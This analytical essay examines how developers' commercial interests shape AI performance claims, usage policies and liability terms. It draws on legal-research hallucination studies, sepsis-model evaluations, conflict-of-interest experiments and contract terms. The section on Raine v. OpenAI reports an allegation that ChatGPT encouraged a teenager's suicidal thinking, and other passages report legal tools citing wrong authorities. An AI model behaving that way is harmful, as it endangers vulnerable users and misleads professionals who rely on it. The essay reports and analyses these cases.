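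A developer's promise can be literally true and still mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. The citation existed, so the answer was "hallucination-free" in the narrowest sense. But a lawyer who relied on it would have been wrong, and the working link would have made the error harder to suspect.

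Magesh and colleagues note that bar associations in New York and California expect lawyers to understand the risks of the technology they use. At the time, legal AI companies had the figures that lawyers, as deployers, would need to do so for a particular product, but none had published them.

### The sellers' objections

Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company complained that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research. Both criticisms were fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access to AI-Assisted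 Research, which it had called the right product for this work, and the researchers found that it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

In its second reply, Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy. Two lawyers had graded answers to hundreds of questions of the kind customers ask, and a more senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had used types of questions customers rarely ask.

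This could explain part of the difference between 90 and 42 per cent, as could a stricter definition of accuracy. But even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, Westlaw's tool would have reached only 67 per cent. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, perhaps the least natural in the set, so those questions did not lower the overall results. Hallucination rates were also high for general research questions, which the tools are mainly meant to answer. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates do not estimate how often a typical customer gets a wrong answer. They wanted to test whether the sellers had solved the problem, and hard questions are appropriate for that.

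Thomson Reuters also pointed to a notice on the product's home page warning that the product "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". Anthropic uses nearly the same words on its help page. Thomson Reuters conceded that its products could be more explicit about specific limitations, a rare case of a seller agreeing that its guidance was too general.

In the post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis advertised that its product had given accurate answers at more than three times the rate of its rival's. The company said it had promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucination, "not perfection", and acknowledged that no generative AI tool was completely accurate. It did not mention in the post that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about one question in six.

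### Newer tests of legal tools

In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published results for 210 legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialised tools scored between 79 and 81 per cent for accuracy, ChatGPT 80, and lawyers working without AI 71. The specialised tools did better than ChatGPT at citing reliable authorities. These figures can't be compared with the Stanford ones to measure progress, because the questions, grading and products were all different.

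The largest sellers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the benchmark. vLex joined but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark did not suit tools for large organisations. LexisNexis had also pulled out of an earlier Vals test, telling Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Any of these reasons may be true, but the test is not fully independent for sellers that can leave after taking it, because the published results will tend to come from products whose sellers were content with their scores.

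All the systems in the Vals test struggled with questions that covered several states, scoring an average of 11 points lower on them. Westlaw and LexisNexis now advertise services that answer such questions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise of "current and thorough findings" from all 50 states, and notes that LexisNexis gives few technical details of its version.

Lawyers may not find a current error rate for the product they use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that researchers test legal AI slowly while the field changes fast, and that each study covers particular tools and tasks. In one of the studies it reviews, newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones. The legal news site beSpacific, in *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), warns against applying the Stanford figures to today's products. It also reports that in April 2026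 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. The upgrade therefore did not eliminate such errors, though a single brief can't establish how often they occur.

### Where the gaps come from

A developer can improve a performance figure without changing the product by choosing a favourable definition. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three established definitions of sepsis and got 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A seller who saw all three could choose the highest. For its new version, Epic reported results for the definition that gave the middle value. Its earlier use of billing codes does not need a commercial explanation either, because the codes are cheap and convenient and independent researchers use them too. LexisNexis's narrow promise is harder to explain without a commercial motive, because it appeared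 in advertising, where a lawyer would naturally read "hallucination-free" as a statement about the answers. The seller of a hospital's note-writing tool could similarly count only false statements as errors, so that an omitted allergy would not lower the tool's score. Advertised hallucination rates have already led to a settlement between Texas and Pieces, a company that sells clinical AI.

The method of counting matters as much as the definition. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's new version, untuned, on 31,951 hospitalisations. The model scored 0.86, in line with Epic's claims, when they used only its highest prediction for each hospitalisation, taken before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. It scored 0.62 when they judged every hourly prediction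 on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The first method makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient sets off long before falling ill. It is the usual method in medical research, and Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also used it for their main results, so a seller who follows the convention will publish a flattering figure even without intending to.

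An easier test population has a similar effect. At Mass General Brigham, 68 per cent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a serious infection. The area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only patients admitted from the emergency department were counted. Dutta and colleagues had nothing to sell and published both figures, so a mixed population does not in itself indicate bias. The choice of questions in the legal case is more suspect. Testing on customers' usual questions is sensible, but only Thomson Reuters knows what those questions are, and it replied with a single overall figure that nobody else could check.

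Some gaps reflect a change of setting. When Wong and colleagues ran Epic's old version in the background at their four health systems, it scored from 0.65 to 0.84 against the same clinical definition. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a separate study of nine hospitals, which found that the old version did worse where sepsis was more common. Michigan also had the lowest score of the four systems for the new version, so the 2021 result may have been low partly because Michigan's patients are hard to predict. Such gaps can arise without any commercial interest, but a seller that knows how much results vary can still be at fault if its guidance gives only a narrow range from a few sites.

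Selective reporting is the cause most closely tied to commercial interest, because someone has to see the results and choose which to report. LexisNexis's post about the Stanford study is a clear example. The withdrawals from the Vals tests are weaker evidence, because the missing scores might have been good. Academics can also report selectively, since journals and newspapers favor striking results, but that would tend to make products look worse.

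Epic had much the same reason to publish a high figure in 2022 as for the first version, but outsiders confirmed only the later figure. Commercial interest alone therefore does not explain the gap between Epic's first figure and the outside results. By 2022, Epic had adopted a better definition and let hospitals train the model on their own patients. It also knew that researchers would check. This fits the prediction that disclosure improves under outside scrutiny, although the redesign began before the critical paper came out.

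### How testers choose their targets

Published tests probably overstate how far a typical seller's figure is from the truth, because researchers do not pick products at random. Singh examined a widely used model that nobody outside the company had tested, and Magesh and colleagues chose tools whose sellers had made remarkable claims. Published tests could also understate the gap, because a company that refuses access may never appear in the literature. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues had to paste in each question by hand, which limited them to a small number of questions.

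Critics have interests too. A paper that finds fault with a well-known product gets more attention than one that confirms the developer's claims, and the Michigan study drew wide press coverage. Vals makes its money from evaluations. Hospital researchers may instead favor the product, because their employers have already paid for the software and trained staff to use it. These interests don't settle whether a particular result is right, but readers can look for safeguards such as questions registered in advance or scores hidden from clinicians. They can also look at what critics do when a product improves. Wong and Singh, who reported the 0.63 in 2021, were among the researchers who confirmed Epic's figures for the new version in 2026.

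## Experiments on paid advisers, paid auditors and warnings

Too much changed between the two versions of Epic's sepsis model to isolate the effect of commercial interest on the published figures. Researchers could isolate it in an experiment by giving two groups of writers the same test results, randomly choosing one group to earn more when the product sells, and comparing what the groups tell deployers. No published experiment appears to have done this with an AI company's guidance. The best evidence therefore comes from other fields, where researchers have changed how advisers or auditors are paid and measured how their reports changed.

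### The nearest experiments on AI

The closest recent work on AI is *RiskRAG* (2025), which presents a tool that drafts a risk report for a particular model and use. The tool's creators compared its reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards in studies involving 181 AI developers, designers and media professionals. The reports were more specific and easier to act on, and they led readers to choose between models more cautiously. This suggests that better documentation would change what deployers do. The studies do not show whether the writer's pay matters, because they varied the document's content and not the writer's interests. The creators were also testing their own tool, and a more cautious choice of model is not always better.

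*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines the GovAI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their own AI products to public bodies. The paper studies how vendors and city officials use the form, but it does not vary who fills it in.

An experiment on real guidance would be hard to run without a developer's help, and accepting that help creates another conflict of interest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to declare all support from AI companies, including access to their models, because such support can subtly influence which tasks researchers choose, what they measure and what they report.

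### Advisers paid for high estimates

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure, the most common remedy for a conflict of interest. Cain gives the full design and results in a doctoral dissertation with the same title.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play a game with six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Those acting as advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. They also earned a bonus for accuracy on a private estimate, which let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

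The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed a jar's value accurately. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the advice told the estimator about the adviser's incentive.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
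|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when the estimator did not know about the conflict, and $7.10 more when the estimator did. These averages exclude two suggestions from one adviser, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000. Cain and his co-authors suggest that an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They also suggest that an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms, calling them strategic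 exaggeration and moral licensing.

Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but the change was not statistically significant and did not offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew significantly and their earnings fell, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed significance. In the last three rounds everyone learned the true values afterwards, and estimators still did no better, although three rounds gave them little time to learn.

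The harm to estimators is less certain than the effect on advisers. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed guesses towards the truth. An undisclosed conflict did not increase estimators' errors. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents below the true average, although individual guesses missed by more, some too high and others too low.

In a second experiment, 261 participants advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university, a task people are better at. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out any disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict about $255,000. A later replication again found that disclosure made the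 advice more biased, but found little or no evidence that it changed estimators' guesses or their accuracy. Across the two studies, however, estimators earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when advisees could punish bad advice, or when the setting reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. They object that bad advice in these experiments was often plainly a lie. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many still gave a figure outside it. Real advisers can usually claim that they meant well, and often they did. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the distinction between lying and giving bad advice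 in good faith helps in applying either set of findings to AI. Disclosure backed by outside re-tests might stop a developer from publishing a false benchmark score, but a hopeful description of how well a note-writing tool works in noisy rooms is much harder to call a lie.

The advisers' behaviour is the most relevant result for usage guidance. People who gain from a flattering answer shade their advice within the range they can defend, and they may do so even when readers know about their interest. The comparison between hidden and disclosed interests is less relevant, since every hospital already knows that the seller wrote the manual. The experiments are also an imperfect comparison because a student writes down one number for a stranger, while several departments of a company may work on a document that a court may later read.

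### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A regulator can try to remove a conflict of interest instead of disclosing it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

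Under the existing rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. They chose an auditor for each of these plants by lot and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees, and the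 least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The figures for reformed plants in this table are calculated from the differences that Duflo and colleagues report.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
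| According to re-checks | 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the usual system, auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention. They reported airborne particle levels between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit at 73 per cent of plants, but re-checks found levels in that range at only 19 per cent.

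Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the usual system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme readings under the usual system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

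Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately.

The result applies most directly to outside evaluators whom an AI developer selects and pays. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers or their contractors evaluate the risks of some prominent models, and society needs assessments from people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Gujarat's experience supports that advice and suggests that qualifications and rotation rules achieve little while the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The result applies less directly to model cards, because a company's own employees usually write them, but a regulator could re-run a random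 fifth of the tests that a card reports.

Other conditions in Gujarat have no obvious counterpart for AI usage guidance. Each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, whereas nobody has set a limit for omitted allergies or agreed how to count them. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. Without such penalties, honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

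### Company-funded drug trials

Medicine has many more cases of sellers testing their own products, although most of the evidence is observational. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

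| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found benefits that favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as moderate and that of the evidence on conclusions as low. Harms are the subject closest to usage guidance, but the results of the four papers on them are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

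Researchers disagree about the cause. Lundh and colleagues believe that sponsorship biases studies in ways the standard checklist for judging a trial does not detect. On that checklist, company-funded studies did about as well as others, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). Sterne (2013) had already argued in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* that companies generally run their trials competently. He thought the problems were mainly unreported results and the choice of comparison treatments, so reviewers should search for missing results instead of marking down every sponsored trial. Supporters of adding funding to the checklist reply that reviewers cannot identify and measure every way that bias enters.

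Sterne's main example is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial that Merck funded, patients who took Vioxx were five times as likely to have a heart attack as those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. The published paper explained the difference in Merck's favour, by suggesting that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, four years after the figure was published and after an estimated 80 million people had taken the drug. A system card could also report accurate numbers but mislead readers by how it explains them.

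Companies may also fund trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives under different sponsors. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, alone funded 14 trials against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In the trials with other funding, it did better in one out of three.

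Across all the drugs, effectiveness appeared 49 per cent higher when a drug's manufacturer sponsored the trial. Differences in dosage, trial length and the kinds of patients explained little of this. Most of it arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect became smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005. Other changes in medical publishing at the time may have contributed, but trials on the main public register also showed a smaller effect than unregistered ones. Oostrom found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker comparisons, so the Cochrane ratios reflect those choices as well as the effect of sponsorship on a given comparison.

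Results that favour the sponsor remain common in newer trials. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Trials become highly cited partly because they report successes, so these rates are probably higher than in medical research generally.

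Selective publication applies to AI guidance too, since developers choose which tests to publish. They could also adopt the remedy by registering their planned safety tests in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did with their legal questions. The 49 per cent figure cannot be applied to model cards, because drug trials have standard outcomes and large public registers, while AI developers mostly choose their own measures. The effect of commercial interest on model cards could be larger or smaller.

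### Templates for writers and warnings for readers

Asking developers to document their models might make them think harder about harm, which Winecoff and Bogen identify as one of the main ways documentation could improve how companies manage risk. However, researchers sometimes evaluate a documentation scheme only by having its inventors, or another group, fill it in for an example. This can show that a template is usable, but not that an engineer with a deadline would write anything different because of it. Winecoff and Bogen warn that a scheme that produces good documents in a research setting may fail in a company. The tens of thousands of unfilled risk templates on Hugging Face suggest that a blank heading does little to get people to write about risks, at least when they upload models without anyone checking the card.

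Even a complete warning may not change what readers do. In another test that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the American population, and accurate answers improved their chances of winning cash prizes. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone trying to make them answer too high, and others read that the person was trying to make them answer too low. A third group read that the suggestions were random, and the rest read only that someone "may have been trying" to influence them.

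None of these warnings had a significant effect. The high and low suggestions moved answers about 0.7 standard deviations apart overall, so the students clearly failed to ignore them. With an average of only 28 students per wording, the test could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings.

The vague wording resembles the notices on AI products that outputs may occasionally be inaccurate. However, the students were reading about the source of a number, not about errors made by an AI system. They also had no way to look up the answer, whereas a doctor who learns that a tool tends to omit allergies when several people are speaking can check its notes from those conversations against the recording.

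Readers sometimes trust a source less because of who paid for it. Oostrom cites a 2012 experiment in which Kesselheim and colleagues asked doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials, with the funding statement chosen at random. The doctors gave less weight to trials described as funded by drug companies. A hospital could treat a developer's model card with the same caution, but distrusting all model cards from developers would penalise careful developers along with careless ones, and it would not show the hospital which failures a card leaves out.

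Candour in one part of a document may increase trust in the rest. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. If deployers react to system cards the same way, a frank section on cyberattacks could make them more willing to believe a vague one on clinical errors.

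## Acceptable-use policies in contracts, lawsuits and enforcement

Unlike a system card, an acceptable-use policy is part of the developer's contract with a hospital, so the hospital can't ignore it without breaking a promise. The contract also helps decide who pays if the note-writing tool leaves out an allergy. Lawyers write such terms to protect their client, so commercial interest should be easier to see in them than in a model card. Critics often say the policies mainly protect the developer. Most of the liability clauses support that criticism, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon counts against it.

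### What customers may not do

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Some restrictions shut out competitors or particular industries. Developers alone decided what counted as acceptable, and they rarely explained how they enforced their rules. Klyman also warned that strict enforcement could obstruct researchers and useful applications.

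The largest developers' current policies overlap heavily, including Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Anthropic's has 15 headings of general prohibitions, from weapons and child abuse to election interference. Many of the rules in these policies protect third parties, since the victims of malware or fraud are usually strangers to both developer and customer. Google reserves the right to make exceptions where it thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm, so it keeps the final decision even on uses it forbids.

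Other prohibitions protect the developer's market. All three companies forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. In November 2026 OpenAI extended its rule to cover labelling, ranking or selecting training data for such models, even if the customer never trains one. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, since training on a model's outputs can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. That may be sincere, but the rule covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own, whether or not they are dangerous.

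OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", in the same list as threats and weapons development. The same policy permits evaluation and benchmarking, so a hospital could probably count how often a model omits allergies, but a researcher who tried to provoke dangerous medical advice might violate the policy. Anthropic likewise requires permission before anyone tries to bypass its safeguards. Both companies have good reason for these rules, because attackers could call themselves testers, but the rules also let each company decide who may look for certain failures in its own product.

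Publicity clauses could also affect what deployers learn from one another. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 barred both sides from making any public statement about their relationship without written permission. A hospital that wanted to publish its error counts would need a lawyer to work out whether the clause applied, and OpenAI would presumably permit praise more readily. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers agree to consider in good faith any request for a quotation from one of their executives about why they use the product.

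### What customers must do

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and public benefits, before anyone relies on them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. An earlier policy made the customer's business responsible for accuracy. The written policy has therefore moved responsibility from the business towards the individual reviewer, for example from a hospital towards the doctor who signs.

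This rule may not cover a note-writing tool, because Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarising that does not itself amount to a high-risk recommendation. A tool that suggested a new dose would need the review, but one that only wrote down what doctor and patient said probably would not, even though such a tool can make errors like omitting an allergy. A broader clause in the commercial terms then applies, under which customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. They must also tell their users to check factual statements, which may be "false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date. That warning is accurate for a note that omits an allergy, but a doctor cannot learn from it how often such omissions happen or when to check for them.

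A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day would need about 33 hours of doctors' time daily to check them all carefully, at two minutes each. If it knew that nearly all omissions occurred in the tenth of consultations with more than two speakers, it could check those closely in a little over three hours.

OpenAI forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions" without human review in 12 areas, including medicine. In OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) the phrase was "high-stakes decisions". The new wording also covers transactions and submissions, which matters now that customers use agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In similar areas, Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights.

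The companies differ more on disclosure. Anthropic requires its customers to tell people who receive high-risk advice that AI helped produce it, and to identify public-facing chatbots as AI. Customers need not name Anthropic or its model, so a patient who received bad advice could not easily tell whose model produced it. This weakens reputation as a check on the developer. OpenAI's usage policies contain no general requirement to disclose the use of AI, but they forbid suggesting that an AI holds professional credentials.

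### Medical disclaimers

OpenAI's rules on medical use are in tension with the products it sells. The medical-use section of its *Service terms* (2026) states that the company's services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", but an earlier section contains rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI tells customers of that product to verify its information and to use independent judgment in decisions about a patient, without relying primarily on the output. It also forbids them to analyse medical images with the product.

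These last two instructions closely follow the conditions under which American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The resemblance suggests that whoever drafted them had the product's regulatory status in mind. They may also be good clinical advice, but a hospital should not assume that OpenAI chose them because tests had found those uses to be the riskiest.

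Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit any use in clinical practice. These terms cover one way of buying access to Google's Gemini models and do not govern Google's cloud platform, so a hospital would have to ask its integrator which service the tool uses. The hospital cannot learn from the ban how well Gemini writes clinical notes. Google gives more information about models that control robots. It warns that it has not tested them with every make of hardware, that they may act unpredictably, and that customers should keep them out of safety-critical work.

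Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) interprets a change to OpenAI's rules as an effort to protect the company from lawsuits. Some lawyers had welcomed the change as a ban on legal advice, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked. When a company forbids a use that its product still performs, it shifts some of the blame to the user. The rule still gives clients some protection if the businesses that serve them obey it and involve a lawyer.

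OpenAI used to be more involved in judging its customers' plans. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021. In October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval, and the next month it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead. Reviewing every application would hardly be practical today, but a review before launch gave OpenAI a chance to tell a customer that a use was unsuitable. For most uses, customers now have to decide that themselves. OpenAI still requires approval for national security work and for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

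### Who carries which risk

The table lists the standard business terms. The OpenAI entries on warranties, claims and caps come from the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version in force since 1 January 2026. In April 2026, federal purchasing officials approved an edition for the US government that keeps the same clauses on outputs and documentation.

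| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output is wrong | Customer | Customer, "solely" | Customer |
| An agent does something harmful | Customer must keep agents within the policy | Customer | Customer, "solely" |
| The service does not match its documentation | Customer, because the service comes "as is" | OpenAI, up to the cap | Separate general terms |
| An output infringes a copyright | Anthropic, with exceptions | OpenAI, with exceptions | Google, for listed cloud services |
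| Someone sues the developer over a customer's use | Customer, if the claim concerns its inputs or a breach of policy | Customer, if the claim concerns its application, its content or a breach | Separate general terms |
| The most a customer can usually recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | Separate general terms |

Suppose an integrator pays OpenAI $200,000 a year, and the integrator's note-writing tool omits a patient's penicillin allergy. The patient suffers serious harm, sues the integrator and wins $3 million. If the integrator blames the model and tries to recover the money from OpenAI, it can get at most $200,000 unless it proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It might get less, because the terms also exclude indirect losses.

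The patient could sue OpenAI instead, since someone who never signed the contract is not bound by its cap. But the integrator has promised to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party's claim relates to the integrator's application, and the cap does not limit that promise. As written, the contract could let OpenAI pass the whole $3 million on to the integrator. A court might refuse to enforce that, and an integrator with good lawyers would try to negotiate different terms.

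Anthropic asks for a narrower promise, that customers cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break the usage policy or certain other terms. If the hospital skipped a review that the policy required, the promise would apply. If everyone followed the policy, Anthropic would have to argue that the claim related to an input, the recording of the consultation. Requiring human review therefore has a financial function as well as a protective one, because a breach can move the cost of an accident from the developer to the customer.

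The developers do accept one large risk. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, and Anthropic expressly includes the data it used for training. Google Cloud makes a similar promise about training data and outputs for a list of products that includes Gemini on Vertex AI. Customers cannot inspect the training data, so it makes sense for the developer to be responsible for it.

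The same argument partly applies to error rates, but none of the three makes a comparable promise about a false or incomplete output that injures someone. Customers also affect the error rate, so developers have a legitimate reason not to pay for every mistake. That would justify sharing the risk, but it is a weaker argument for leaving nearly all of it with the customer.

OpenAI's warranty also gives it a reason to be vague. The company promises that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation stated that a product omitted allergies from fewer than 2 per cent of notes, a customer who measured 5 per cent could claim that OpenAI had broken its promise. The customer could not make that claim if the documentation said only that "outputs may contain errors". This incentive applies to any text that counts as documentation under the contract, which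 may or may not include system cards. Anthropic gives no such warranty, so it doesn't have this reason to be vague, but its customers have less protection.

### Terms for large and public customers

A powerful customer can get better terms. In its terms for the US government, OpenAI dropped the customer's promise to cover third-party claims. It also agreed that the liability cap would not apply to fraud, or to death or injury caused by its own negligence. Bargaining power may not be the only reason, since federal law generally prevents agencies from accepting open-ended liabilities. The government is still solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

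Most hospitals and schools have neither the bargaining power nor the special law. Even the trustees of California State University, a very large public system, started from the seller's form. Their agreement with OpenAI (2026) has the company's form version number at the foot of the page.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has used its terms as a defence in court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from people who could have helped. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn.

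In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed it at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product. OpenAI's terms required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited users from using the product for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also cited a clause against relying on outputs as the only source of truth, and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

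The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had designed it to work. The Raines also allege that OpenAI loosened its instructions to the model before his death, so that it continued conversations about suicide that it would once have refused. If this is true, OpenAI prohibited users from doing something that its own design choices made easier. OpenAI's defence and the family's reply are claims made in a lawsuit, not court findings.

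In American product liability law, misuse usually excuses a seller only if the seller could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that lists self-harm among its prohibited uses has evidently thought of it. An acceptable-use policy that helps a developer blame the user can therefore also help the plaintiff prove that the developer foresaw the danger. This could discourage developers from listing specific misuses, much as fear of lawsuits can discourage them from admitting specific faults.

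### The Florida State University case

In 2026, in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn. American courts distinguish two duties to warn. The first is to warn people about what someone else may do. Courts generally impose it only where there is a special relationship, such as between a therapist and a patient who threatens a particular person. The second is a seller's duty to warn about dangers in its own product.

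The difference matters to deployers because a court could decide that a developer need not alert strangers to a violent user and still hold that it must warn a hospital about omitted allergies. If the court held that the developer owed the hospital no warning, it would never reach the question of whether the guidance was adequate, and developers who could rely on that argument would face less legal risk from incomplete guidance.

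OpenAI can argue in one case that a user broke its written rules and in another that it owed no warning. These arguments are consistent, since the facts differ and defendants often plead several defences. But both place responsibility for preventing harm mainly on someone other than OpenAI, as the business terms do.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

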